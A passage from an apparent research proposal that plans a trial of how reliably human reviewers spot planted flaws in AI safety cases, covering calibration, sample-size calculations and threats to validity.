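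Calibration is harder to measure because the researchers decide how many cases are flawed. If half of the cases are sound but reviewers give an average probability of 80% that a case is sound, they may just be assuming that the trial resembles their normal work. The trial can show which format makes reviewers more confident, but not how overconfident they are in their jobs.

### How many reviewers it would take

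Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference in d′ between the one-sided case and the risk case, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of flawed cases that each group has to judge, and also the number of sound ones, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / D²

D is the difference in d′, which is 0.51 here. V₁ and V₂ describe how much chance affects each group's d′, and both are about 4.5 with these hit and false-alarm rates. The formula gives about 280 judgments of flawed cases and 280 of sound ones per group. Each reviewer judges three of each, so the trial needs about 93 reviewers per group, or about 370 for all four groups.

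Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no decisions. If they follow the bell curves that d′ assumes, using them would cut n to about 150 and the total to about 200 reviewers. But six judgements by the same person aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need 1.5 times as many people (1 + 5 × 0.1), bringing the total back to 300.

At half a day per safety case, the reviews would take 900 working days. There may not be 300 professional reviewers of AI safety cases, and those who exist have other work. A more realistic trial would include as many of these reviewers as possible, but mainly recruit safety engineers from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and check whether the two groups respond similarly. Researchers could first test the materials on language models to weed out flaws that are too obvious or impossible to find. The models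 couldn't replace the human participants, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgements but didn't help weaker models do so.

### What could go wrong

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because they may stand out more and because the annex always contains a clue. When a developer never runs an important test, there may be no clue, and only someone with outside knowledge could object. The trial should include some flaws of this kind and report their results separately.

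The sound copies will also have flaws that nobody planted, since Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three of the cases they read. A reviewer who refuses a "sound" case because of a genuine flaw would count as raising a false alarm. Both copies contain the same accidental flaws, so this shouldn't favour either one, but it would make the difference between them harder to detect. Independent engineers should look for these flaws in the sound copies and repair them before the trial starts.

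Six pairs of safety cases would be too few, even with 300 reviewers. In Brenner and colleagues' study, the effect of reading one side varied widely between legal disputes, and recruiting more students would not have reduced that variation. Researchers testing professional reviewers should probably write at least 20 pairs and give each reviewer a different selection, although writing that many would be expensive.

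Finally, reviewers who know they are in an experiment will look for flaws harder than usual. A regulator could avoid this by getting her staff's general consent and then slipping an occasional planted case into their ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Afterwards the reviewers would learn which flaws they had missed.
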